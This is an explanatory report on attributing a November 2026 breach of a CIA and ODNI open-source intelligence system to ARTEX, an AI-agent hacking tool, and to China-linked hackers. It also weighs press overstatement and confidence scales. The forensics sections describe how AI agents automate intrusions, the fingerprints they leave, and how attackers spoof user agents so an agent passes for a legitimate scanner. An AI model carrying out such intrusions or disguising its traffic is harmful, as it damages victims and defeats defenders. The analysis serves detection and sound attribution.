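# Attribution of the November 2026 CIA and ODNI breach to the ARTEX AI tool and to China

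## The breached system, the ARTEX tool and the levels of attribution

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified computer system that the CIA and other US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. Unnamed people with knowledge of the case tied the break-in to ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to carry out the stages of a computer intrusion, and saw some early signs of a connection to China. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), a summary of a later Times story, officials were quite confident by 4 December that hackers affiliated with China were responsible.

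### The system

The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of the Times report that broke the story, gives the fullest description of the system. It is a computer network used to look for intelligence insights in public material, which intelligence officers call open-source intelligence. "Open-source" has a different meaning for software such as ARTEX, whose code anyone may read and copy. The breach affected the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with satellite images and maps.

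Open-source intelligence can draw on social media posts, satellite imagery, commercial data sets and much other online material, some of which costs money. Data brokers sell information that can be very revealing, especially when a buyer combines several data sets. For example, phone locations reveal little about a person until someone matches them with home addresses. Analysts also use open-source material alongside secret sources when they form their judgements.

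A thief might also want access to such a system to see what the agencies do with its raw material. That material is not secret, Ben Bernstein, who manages cybersecurity advisers at the security firm Huntress, told Starks (2026) in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, and the value to an adversary lies in seeing how the agencies use it. Someone who can watch what analysts search for and which topics they follow learns a good deal about US priorities and blind spots without opening a classified file. Bernstein added that these networks are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the public internet to work. He was describing what a system of this type could reveal. The people who spoke to the Times said that no classified material was in jeopardy, but it was unclear what information the hackers had actually reached.

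### ARTEX

Eleven days before the breach became public, the FBI issued a FLASH, an alert that gives network defenders technical details of a current threat. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes the program as a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Human testers survey the target, look for a way in, try to widen their access and see what data they could take. ARTEX gives this work to AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to pursue a goal. The user states an objective in ordinary language, the program turns it into machine commands, and specialised agents execute them with little further work from the user. According to the FBI, this lets people with minimal technical skill run several complex intrusions at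 once, and some intrusions have gone from the choice of a target to privileged access, the kind an administrator has, in under three hours.

ARTEX connects to language models from outside providers and has none of its own. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among these models. So the engineer who wrote the tool, the company that built the model and the person who launched the intrusion can be three separate parties in three countries.

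The FBI's alert refers to "super intelligence" (SI) agents where nearly everyone else would write "AI", as Stanton (2026) also points out in *What is ARTEX?*. The term does not mean that the systems exceed human ability. Ordinary customers can use the models on the FBI's list.

A developer who goes by "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The Times report identifies the developer as a Chinese engineer. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 users had bookmarked the project with a GitHub star. The developer said the tool was for authorised security testing within defined limits. Hackers were using it for attacks by August at the latest, and on 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer made the GitHub page unavailable.

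By then the withdrawal could achieve little. The FBI found that ARTEX was still spreading through forks (copies that other people modify and distribute), versions adapted for particular languages or regions, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control panels used to run the program, exposed on the internet. The true number is probably much higher, since the count misses consoles behind firewalls. Some of the consoles counted may belong to legitimate testers.

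The tool was also widely known before anyone publicly connected it with the CIA. Stanton reported that a post about the alert from the FBI's Dallas office had drawn more than 5 million views by 17 November.

### Tool, operator and sponsor

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. The word covers findings at three levels, and much confusion comes from treating them as one:

- **Tool:** the software that did the work.
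- **Operator:** the person or group that ran the intrusion.
- **Sponsor:** the government or organisation for which the operator worked, if there was one.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) similarly separates the machine, the perpetrator and the adversary who is ultimately responsible. Its machine level concerns the computers an attack passed through, whereas the early public claims about the CIA breach concerned a piece of software. Both present the same difficulty, because computers and programs can pass from one user to another.

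Lin illustrates the levels with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Investigators trace the traffic to a computer in Arkansas owned by an 84-year-old. Somebody had taken it over from a machine in Greece, whose address leads to a man called George. This identifies the machine but not the operator, because a stranger may have stolen George's login. Suppose the investigators then find that George asked about security at the San Francisco site in a private forum eight days before the attack, and that this and other clues persuade them that he did it. They still have not identified a sponsor. George is a Chinese citizen who attacked from Greece, and he belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. The officer had recently complained over dinner about the San Francisco site. Investigators could plausibly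 blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and further study of the computers would not show which was responsible.

Each level of attribution needs different evidence. Technical traces can identify a program or a machine. To identify the operator, investigators usually need evidence that ties the trace to a known person or group, such as a provider's records or a history of earlier intrusions. Identifying the sponsor means establishing who wanted the intrusion carried out. Lin sees this as a political judgement as well as a factual one, because states have no settled convention on when a government is responsible for hackers who are its citizens or who work from its territory.

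Findings at one level can still help at another. For example, a tool nearly identifies the operator if only one group has it, but is much weaker evidence if anyone can download it. The officials' phrase "China-linked" applies mainly to the operator level. It describes hackers with some tie to China, who might be intelligence officers, hired contractors or people working for themselves, and does not by itself mean the Chinese government ordered the intrusion.

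### Kinds of evidence

The US intelligence agencies have a common guide to this work, *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which ODNI issued in September 2018. The web page ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* presents it as a collection of best practices, with a simple scheme for describing an attribution when the information is incomplete or contradictory. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the US Congress, draws on the guide for its list of what investigators examine:

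- the attackers' tradecraft, meaning their techniques and procedures
- the malware and what it did
- the infrastructure, such as the servers that sent commands to the malware
- the intent, including the reasons for choosing a particular victim
- outside sources, such as reports by security firms, think tanks and the press.

Investigators are then supposed to test rival explanations before they name anyone.

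A well-known case from 2013, before the guide was published, shows how much such evidence it can take to identify a sponsor. The security firm Mandiant had seven years of intrusions to draw on when it studied a group that it called APT1, which had been stealing data since 2006. As Lin recounts, the infrastructure led to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai, and most of the remote sessions that Mandiant examined used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. The victims' industries matched those that China had named as strategic. Mandiant then found a Chinese military unit in the same area with a similar mission and similar resources, and a memo about a special fibre-optic line that a state telecoms company had provided for it. On this basis, Mandiant concluded with high confidence that APT1 belonged with the unit. Even so, it was unsure of the real names behind the online identities, and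 it allowed for the remote possibility that another secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

### Likelihood and confidence

The 2018 guide, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, sets out three confidence levels for attribution. High confidence means investigators believe the case beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence favours a particular actor but leaves significant gaps.

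A more general rule applies to all analytic reports by the intelligence agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), fixes the words that analysts may use for probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
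| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is weaker than many readers would guess, because an analyst can use the word correctly while believing there is a 45 per cent chance of being wrong.

The levels of attribution also need separate estimates because uncertainty compounds from one level to the next. Suppose an analyst thinks it 85 per cent probable that a China-linked group ran an intrusion and, if so, 85 per cent probable that the Chinese government ordered it. Each judgement counts as "very likely", but the probability that both are true is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent, which is only "likely".

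Confidence is separate from likelihood. Under the directive, it reflects the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of source material. An analyst can think something very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because, for example, it rests on a single informant. To keep the two distinct, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. However, the directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The 2018 guide does, but its definitions blur the distinction because "beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how probable the conclusion is as well as the quality of the evidence.

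The directive also requires analysts to separate what the intelligence shows from what they assume, consider plausible alternatives and explain how a new judgement differs from an earlier one. These rules govern written intelligence products. They do not cover purely law-enforcement information or an official's remarks to a reporter. "Quite confident", the press paraphrase of 4 December, is on neither scale, and "likely" in a headline need not mean 55 to 80 per cent.

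Neither document seems to have a successor. ODNI signed the present directive in January 2015, and its later amendments deal with training and with the office that hears complaints about analysis. They do not change the scales. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the directive, and a former analyst who proposes a new likelihood scale in The Cipher Brief treats the directive's scale as the current one. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products, partly because they fell short of the intelligence agencies' tradecraft standards. The Congressional Research Service was still relying on the 2018 guide in May 2026.

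The same paper ranks public claims of attribution by their authority. Court findings come first, followed by indictments, on-the-record government statements and the published research of security firms. Next come "supposed sources", mostly statements that the press attributes to unidentified officials and that outsiders cannot check. Conjecture ranks lowest and includes victims' own claims about who attacked them. The people who linked the CIA breach to ARTEX and China spoke anonymously, which makes them supposed sources. The agencies don't fit neatly into the ranking because they are both victims and government bodies, but a formal ODNI statement naming the hackers would carry far more authority than anything in the first reports. When the story broke, the CIA declined to comment, and an ODNI official told the Times that the agencies' critical capabilities had not been disrupted.

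## What was reported between 24 November and 6 December 2026

The public attribution to China comes from two New York Times reports, published ten days apart, that relied on anonymous sources. Other reporters confirmed the breach through their own sources, but the news agencies and websites that picked up the story cited the Times for the link to China.

### The first Times report, 24 November

Dustin Volz, Tyler Pager and Julian E. Barnes wrote the first report, which The Straits Times reprinted. They attributed the news of the breach to US officials and other people familiar with the matter, without saying how many. Two people said the breach had affected ODNI and the NGA as well as the CIA, and one of them added that the issue was resolved.

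The link to ARTEX came from "some of the people familiar with the matter". The reporters wrote that the intrusion "was believed" to be the work of hackers who used the tool, but did not say who believed it. It could have been the investigators' own finding or something the sources had heard from colleagues. The report also gave no grounds for the belief. Investigators might have found ARTEX files on a server or recognised its network traffic. They might also have guessed that the hackers used an AI tool from the speed of the intrusion, which would be much weaker evidence.

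The reporters were more cautious about China. They wrote that investigators did not know who was responsible, but that two people saw initial signs that China "may be behind it". ARTEX was the only sign the reporters named, so the case for China depended at least partly on the ARTEX finding, and any doubt about that finding weakened it. They added that, according to Western officials, Chinese intelligence services and their contractors have targeted US agencies for many years. That history would make China a suspect in almost any breach of a US intelligence agency.

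The report did not give the date of the intrusion or explain how the hackers got in. A day later, ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted that nobody had published indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or file names, that other defenders can compare with intrusions into their own systems. Without them, outside researchers could not test the claim about ARTEX.

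Accounts of the timing differ. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), a round-up from the same evening, cites Fox News, whose sources said the CIA, ODNI and FBI were all breached on one day of the previous week. CNN did not yet know when the hackers had struck. According to a later Inquisitr summary, the Independent reported in December that the CIA was breached shortly after the FBI.

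### What other reporters confirmed

CyberScoop and Nextgov, two news sites that cover government technology and security, both confirmed the breach on 24 November. Starks, writing for CyberScoop, cited a source who described a disruption with limited exposure and said that the hack did not involve "our classified networks". The word "our" suggests that the source works at one of the affected agencies, though Starks does not say so. His article does not mention ARTEX or China.

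DiMolfetta's Nextgov article, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026), relied on two people. One confirmed the breach, and the other said the disruption had been resolved and had not affected classified systems. Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that a US official gave the Associated Press similar information.

These reports are good evidence that someone broke into the system, but they add little about ARTEX. ThreatRoundup, citing another news site, The Record, lists both the Times and Nextgov as having reported that the hackers allegedly used the tool. This may not be a second confirmation, because ThreatRoundup does not say whether Nextgov had its own source or was repeating the Times. According to the summary at the top of DiMolfetta's story, his two sources confirmed the breach and its resolution; the summary does not mention a tool.

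Readers also cannot know whether the Times, CyberScoop, Nextgov and the Associated Press spoke to different people, because each newsroom protects its sources. A single official could have confirmed the story to all four.

Some of CNN's sources thought the CIA breach was unconnected to the apparent hack of the FBI's crime database, but Fox News reported that any connection was unclear.

### The second Times report, 4 December

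On 4 December, Volz and Barnes published a follow-up with Glenn Thrush. US officials now told them that China-linked hackers were most likely behind several breaches of government networks, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). The officials named the intelligence system, the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that US police forces share.

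Officials were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had breached the intelligence system, according to Inquisitr. They were less sure of the link to the other two breaches, which Constantin says "some officials and experts" thought likely. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), a report by an Indian news agency, omits this distinction. It says that officials were "more confident" about the intrusions and then lists all three together.

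Officials could also have become considerably "more confident" and still had serious doubts, because ten days earlier investigators did not know who was responsible. "Most likely" can mean either highly probable or just more probable than any alternative. If an analyst gives China-linked hackers a 40 per cent chance of being responsible, criminals 35 per cent and everyone else 25 per cent, China-linked hackers are the most likely culprits, but they probably did not do it. "Quite confident" makes the stronger meaning more plausible for the intelligence system, but the secondary accounts use only "likely" for the FBI and Agriculture Department.

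The officials cited three kinds of evidence, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026):

- the use of ARTEX
- other forensic details from the intrusions
- the choice of targets.

The November report had already mentioned the use of ARTEX, and any observer can weigh the choice of targets. The other forensic details could be the strongest part of the case, since they might tie the intrusion to a known group, but none of the accounts describes them. The Times did have some outside research from the security firm SpyCloud, which examined a server that the hackers appeared to rent.

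The New York Post put more weight on the tool, reporting, according to Inquisitr, that the use of ARTEX in all three attacks was a major sign of Chinese involvement. If officials do rely that heavily on ARTEX, their greater confidence depends on how well they have established that the hackers used it. The accounts of the December report do not give a separate level of confidence for that finding. In November "some of the people" believed that the hackers had used ARTEX, and by December officials were using that finding as evidence of Chinese involvement.

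It is also unclear what changed in those ten days. According to the Post's account, officials became more confident after investigating the breaches, but none of the retellings mentions a new discovery. Investigators may have found something decisive, or they may have seen a pattern when they compared the three breaches. A pattern would be weaker evidence, because it would depend on the less certain links to the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The doubts CNN's sources expressed in November do not necessarily conflict with the December claim, since different China-linked groups could have carried out two unconnected intrusions.

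According to IANS, the Times said it was unclear how serious the breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns, in which hackers try known weaknesses on many networks and enter any that are vulnerable. ARTEX suits this approach because, as Constantin explains, it typically bombards its targets with attacks on known, unpatched flaws. If the hackers got into the intelligence system this way, they may not have chosen it in advance, and the choice of targets would be weaker evidence of who they were.

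YAC News reports that officials and researchers also told the Times it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed at so many break-ins at once. On its face, this counts slightly against attributing the breach to China. The officials said AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That is plausible, but AI would do the same for any other group with the same tool.

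The officials described the hackers only as China-affiliated. They did not say whether the hackers worked for the Chinese military, a private contractor or the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

### The agencies' responses

According to IANS, none of the affected agencies had publicly named a culprit by the evening of 4 December. The agencies gave reporters only brief responses. Reuters also sought comment for its summary of the Times report, which AsiaOne published as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

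| Agency | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Declined to comment to the Times on both reports, and to CyberScoop and CNN. An unnamed CIA official told the Washington Examiner of "a disruption to an unclassified network" and said the issue was resolved. | The Straits Times, IANS, Starks, Inquisitr |
| ODNI | An unnamed official said there had been no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems. ODNI did not immediately respond to CyberScoop. | Inquisitr, Starks |
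| NGA | Did not respond to the Times in November. | The Straits Times |
| FBI | Did not respond to the Times in December, or immediately to Reuters. | IANS, AsiaOne |
| Agriculture Department | Said on 20 November that its systems for paying farmers were down because of a cyber threat. Did not respond to the Times in December. | YAC News, IANS |

The CIA official's remark comes closest to an admission by an affected intelligence agency, but "disruption" could equally describe a failed software update. The ODNI official ruled out certain kinds of harm but did not say that anyone had broken in, so YAC News goes further than the official's quoted words when it writes that ODNI "confirmed an intrusion". The search-engine description of Starks's article makes a similar error in saying that the CIA and ODNI confirmed the breach. In the article, CyberScoop confirmed it and the agencies did not comment.

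Officials who spoke on the record were talking about the FBI breach. President Trump appeared to confirm it in a Fox News interview on 21 November, calling it "not good". The next day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told ABC that the FBI had "an incident" and was dealing with it "in the ordinary course", according to The Straits Times. On 24 November, the Times revealed the breach that had affected Clayton's own office.

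Official alerts about ARTEX did not link the tool to the CIA and ODNI breach. Pavithran notes that the FBI's alert of 13 November did not connect it to breaches of US agencies. If Fox News's sources were right about the date, the CIA and ODNI breach had not yet happened. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US civilian government networks, announced that it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools such as ARTEX, some of them at federal civilian agencies. According to IANS, CISA named no victims and did not attribute the attacks to any country. CISA declined to comment when Reuters asked about the Times's December report.

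### How the claim grew stronger in retelling

The first overstatement was in an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times placed above its reprint of the original report: "investigators suspect China may be behind it". According to the article, investigators did not know who was responsible, but two people familiar with the matter suspected China. Those two may have been investigators, but the article did not say so.

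In December, several headlines left out the uncertainty. The Reuters story on AsiaOne begins by saying that hackers tied to China "are suspected of" using AI tools to breach US agencies, but its headline says they "used AI to breach US agencies". Constantin's article has the same mismatch, with "most likely" in the text and "used" in the headline. Both headlines add "NYT reports", which shows that the claim is second-hand but not that the officials expressed any doubt.

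Reuters was less careful about the tool than about the hackers. It used the phrase "are suspected" for the hackers but wrote that the attacks "involved" ARTEX, with no qualification beyond crediting the Times. A reader could easily conclude that officials had settled which tool the hackers used and that only the hackers' identity was in doubt.

A more serious error is the reference to "classified CIA, FBI systems" in the headline on the page of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The Reuters text below the headline never calls the breached systems classified. The Times described the system as unclassified, and the CIA official and the sources for CyberScoop and Nextgov all said that the breach had not affected classified systems. Reuters wrote of "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI", which is defensible because unclassified information can be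 sensitive. The error makes the breach look far graver than any of the sources claimed. It could also affect a reader's view of who was responsible, since a break-in to a classified network would point more strongly to a capable state.

Other changes moved the claim from hackers with some tie to China towards the Chinese government. In the version on AsiaOne, Reuters calls the breaches the latest sign that "state-backed hackers" are using AI, although the officials had not said who the hackers worked for. Two Indian news agencies also differ in how they report the limits of what the Times knew. IANS writes that it was unclear whether "the activity" went beyond opportunistic probing. ANI, whose text appears in Free Press Journal's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected Of Using AI-Powered Artex Tool To Breach FBI, CIA*, writes of "Beijing's activities" instead, which assumes that the government was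 responsible.

ANI also ran two of Trump's remarks together. Free Press Journal reported that the president played down the disruption by saying, "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us." In the fuller account by IANS, "It's life" was a comment on the recent disruptions, while he made the remark about spying in a Fox News interview shortly before his November summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping. Joined together, they read as though Trump had accepted that China was behind the breaches.

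All these accounts rely on the same Times report, so having several of them does not make the attribution more likely to be true. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to the text in The Jerusalem Post. Constantin's article, published on the afternoon of 6 December, still cited the officials who had spoken to the Times as the source of the attribution.

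## How investigators can tell that ARTEX was used

The Times did not report why its sources believed that hackers had used ARTEX against the CIA system. Investigators can best identify the tool from traces that contain its name. Other traces show only very fast automated activity, which rival AI tools and many ordinary scripts also produce.

Investigators can look for evidence in the victim's logs of requests to its servers, and in any files and accounts the intruders left behind. Sometimes they can also examine the attackers' equipment. In its FLASH of 13 November, the FBI cites an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes scripts on attackers' infrastructure. If investigators find ARTEX on a server and can show that the server attacked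 the victim, they have better evidence than any entry in the victim's logs, because they have the program itself.

### Traces in the FBI's two alerts

In the FLASH, the FBI sorts the techniques hackers used with ARTEX by stage, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. In the cases it describes, hackers sent more than 500 requests to guess the addresses of web directories. They tested what cloud credentials would let them do, with checks that took less than a second. They also listed more than 110,000 entries in Active Directory, the database of users and machines on a Windows network, and installed open-source remote-control programs such as vshell and AdaptixC2. The FBI calls ARTEX's traffic "forensically noisy", meaning that it leaves plenty of records.

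Plentiful records make an intrusion easier to reconstruct, but they don't necessarily identify the tool. Hackers were guessing web addresses and testing credentials with scripts long before ARTEX existed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the agency's alert of 30 November, similarly says that AI hacking tools in general increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the techniques or the weaknesses that hackers exploit. An investigator who matched an intrusion to the FBI's list of techniques would know how the hackers worked, but would have little reason to think they used ARTEX rather than another tool.

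The December notice is more helpful because the FBI tries to distinguish ARTEX from other AI-driven activity, using its own investigations and reports it has received. The clearest sign it gives is the word "artex" in a user agent, the text a program sends to a web server to identify itself, such as a browser's name and version. The FBI's example from ARTEX is "artex-auth-pentest". The notice also covers file names, new accounts and bursts of queries to APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from one another.

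| Trace | Is it particular to ARTEX? |
|---|---|
| "artex" in a user agent | Yes, unless someone else put the word there |
| "artex" in a file name | Yes, with the same exception |
| Related file names, sometimes numbered in sequence | Only weakly, since many scripts number their files |
| Accounts created within seconds | Only weakly, since any script can do this |
| Bursts of traffic and rapid queries to several APIs | No, other AI tools produce them too |
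| Quick changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered credentials | No, these are common to AI agents |

The FBI puts the first four rows under the heading "ARTEX fingerprints", although the numbered names and the rapid creation of accounts are much less distinctive than the word "artex". A summary in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) confuses these signs by telling readers to search for "artex" in new account names. In the notice, the word appears in user agents and file names, and the warning sign for accounts is how quickly the hackers create them.

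*ARTEX Intrusions*, by the security firm Huntress, lists three other traces: more than 270 commands in an hour, strings containing "zz", and leaked "intent IDs", which may be ARTEX's internal labels for the tasks it gives its agents. A person would struggle to send a command about every 13 seconds for an hour, but an ordinary script could go far faster. The speed therefore suggests automation but doesn't identify the program.

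The strings and IDs could be nearly as distinctive as the name if they come from ARTEX's own code. But ARTEX relies on outside language models, and some of its quirks may come from those models. A different hacking tool using the same model might then leave the same quirks.

### What two logs would justify

Suppose a web server's log shows 600 requests from one address in two minutes. The requests go to several login pages and APIs, and whenever one fails, a slightly altered version follows almost at once. The log does not include the name of a program. An investigator can conclude that the activity was automated and has some reason to suspect an AI agent because of the altered requests, but cannot identify the tool as ARTEX from this log.

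A second log shows the same pattern, but a dozen requests carry the user agent "artex-auth-pentest". The server also holds three new files with "artex" and consecutive numbers in their names. The investigator can now conclude that someone very probably used ARTEX, or a program derived from it, against this server.

Some invented numbers show how much the name adds. Say that the investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the hackers used ARTEX or another AI tool. Both kinds of tool nearly always produce fast queries, so the speed leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. Suppose also that the name turns up in 40 per cent of the logs from ARTEX intrusions and in 1 per cent of the logs from other intrusions, where it comes from a forger or an unrelated user of ARTEX. For the second log, the probability of ARTEX is then

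0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01) ≈ 98 per cent.

In the first log the name is missing, which counts slightly against ARTEX:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99) ≈ 38 per cent.

The result for the second log depends heavily on how often the name appears in intrusions that did not use ARTEX. If it appeared in 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, the probability that ARTEX was used would fall from 98 to 80 per cent. Nobody outside the investigation has good figures for this, and the rate could change because the word investigators look for is now public in an FBI notice.

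Even the second log does not establish whether ARTEX got the hackers in. Many strangers probe servers on the public internet, and as ThreatRoundup points out, researchers and authorised testers run ARTEX too. One person might have scanned the server with ARTEX while somebody else broke in by another route. To rule this out, investigators have to trace the sequence of events and show that the activity carrying the ARTEX name led to the entry. This matters particularly for the CIA system, because systems of its type have to stay connected to the internet.

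The hackers might also have used ARTEX for only part of the intrusion. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that hacking groups have used the program to speed up their existing work in surveying networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. "Hackers used ARTEX" could therefore mean that the program carried out the intrusion almost alone, or that it did the scanning and people did the rest.

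### How the identification can fail

The FBI warns that attackers may change the user agent after their first survey of a target, and that it may then contain a copied domain name or a reassuring word such as "authorized". Ferris (2026) explains in *FBI details ARTEX indicators and AI defense advice* that an AI agent can pass for a legitimate security scanner or one of the victim's own internal tools. A log from the break-in may therefore lack the name "artex" even if the attackers used ARTEX. A log that contains the name could also mislead investigators, because any program can put "artex" in its user agent.

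Anyone can fork ARTEX's code and rename its files or change how it behaves, so signs that fit the original program may not fit every version. Some forks may share little more than the name. The accounts of the CIA breach refer only to "ARTEX", so readers cannot tell whether investigators meant the original, a fork or the paid edition. If it was a fork that only one group used, knowing that could help to identify the operator.

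Other AI hacking tools can look like ARTEX. CISA names four of them (Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI) and treats sudden bursts of activity and disabled security software as signs of AI hacking tools in general. The FBI says it published ARTEX's fingerprints because of similarities between AI-driven attacks.

An attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service shows how claims about the same intrusion can differ in precision. The FBI lists it as an ARTEX campaign. According to Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Microsoft says that an AI agent drove it. Huntress describes its own records as "consistent with that", with scripted tools under an operator's direction. It does not say that they rule out every other explanation, and a skilled person with good scripts might leave a similar trail.

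Two copies of the FLASH differ on what the attackers achieved. In the FBI's copy, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts, but the reprint in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The discrepancy is large because a log of sign-in attempts doesn't show that anyone got in.

Network addresses are even weaker evidence. The FBI published 102 of them in December but did not say which attackers had used ARTEX. It also cautions that cloud companies may reassign addresses, so one that belonged to an attacker in October might belong to a harmless business in December. The FBI therefore asks defenders to treat the list as a historical record and check it against other evidence. A match from the right dates could link two intrusions, but it would not by itself show which program the hackers ran.

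Timing alone also does not show that ARTEX was used. The FBI issued its FLASH during a series of failures that included a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at large banks. Stanton found no evidence linking any of them to ARTEX, and several turned out to have technical causes.

### Detection rules and their error rates

Defenders can turn traces like these into rules that search logs automatically. ThreatRoundup mentions a free set of such rules for ARTEX, which, according to a web address on its site, comes from MalwareMustDie, a group of security researchers. The article gives no figures for how often the rules miss ARTEX or wrongly flag something else as ARTEX. The FBI gives no error rates for its fingerprints either, and it qualifies all of them with "may".

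The missing figures matter more for attribution than for defence, because attribution depends on identifying the program correctly. A defender should stop someone who is trying common passwords on every account in an organisation, whichever program they use, so a rule that detects the attack but misidentifies the program is still useful.

To support a claim that hackers used ARTEX, researchers would also need to test a detection rule on attacks that used other AI tools, and preferably on several forks of ARTEX. A rule that raised no false alarms in a month of ordinary web traffic might still go off in every intrusion that used PentAGI or Cairn.

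### What the December notice adds on the government breaches

The FBI's notice offers very little official support for the Times report that officials suspected China-linked hackers, though readers could easily take it as such because it was published the day after. The FBI mentions neither China nor any other country in its account of the attacks or its list of indicators. The notice names no victims, as Constantin (2026) also observes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, and ThreatRoundup notes that it does not give the number of incidents.

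The notice states that hackers have used AI tools in campaigns against government and law enforcement since at least October. The FLASH had already listed government as a target, but not law enforcement. The addition of law enforcement is consistent with the reported breach of the FBI's crime database, but equally consistent with attacks on police forces in other countries, because the FBI describes the campaigns as global.

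CISA has confirmed that hackers have used tools of this kind against federal agencies, which makes the reports about ARTEX more plausible. However, a spokesperson would not say how many agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA also does not say which incidents involved ARTEX and which involved the other tools.

No trace from the CIA and ODNI system appears to be public. ThreatRoundup, which knew of none on 25 November, advised defenders to wait for official updates before acting on the ARTEX claim. Some of the 102 addresses on the FBI's December list could have come from the investigation of the CIA breach, but the FBI does not connect any of them to a particular victim.

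Investigators who can see the system's logs are much better placed than the public to tell whether ARTEX was used, and they could have strong evidence because the program tends to leave its own name behind. If, as Fox News's sources indicated, the breach came only days after the FLASH alert, the alert would have helped investigators recognise ARTEX. But it would also have made ARTEX the obvious explanation for any fast, automated intrusion, including one by hackers using a different tool.

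## Who uses ARTEX and how far its use points to China

If hackers used ARTEX on the CIA system, how much that reveals about them depends on who else uses the program. Security firms have described very few of the people who run it. Most of those they have described are Chinese or write in Chinese, but two of the groups they have named are North Korean.

### Espionage groups linked to China

On 25 November, the day after the Times broke the story, Microsoft named six groups that had abused ARTEX. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the Chinese state backs two of them, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon. US agencies believe Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telecoms companies in 2024. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, reports that Crystal Typhoon was behind the ArcaneDoor attacks on network devices.

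Neither reporter says how many organisations these two groups attacked with ARTEX, or mentions Microsoft linking them to the CIA breach. Salt Typhoon could be on the list because of a few scans or dozens of successful intrusions.

Much more is public about a third group, Storm-0940, which Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft published its findings on 21 October in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Storm-0940 has been active since 2021. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that by September 2026 the group was using ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations, including governments, defence companies and think tanks.

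In the first four days of its best-known campaign, ending on 14 October, the group tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The next day it targeted customers of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service. It had taken control of the digital identities of several ConnectWise applications, which customers had already allowed into their Microsoft 365 systems. The AI agents could therefore sign in as a trusted application, without any employee's password.

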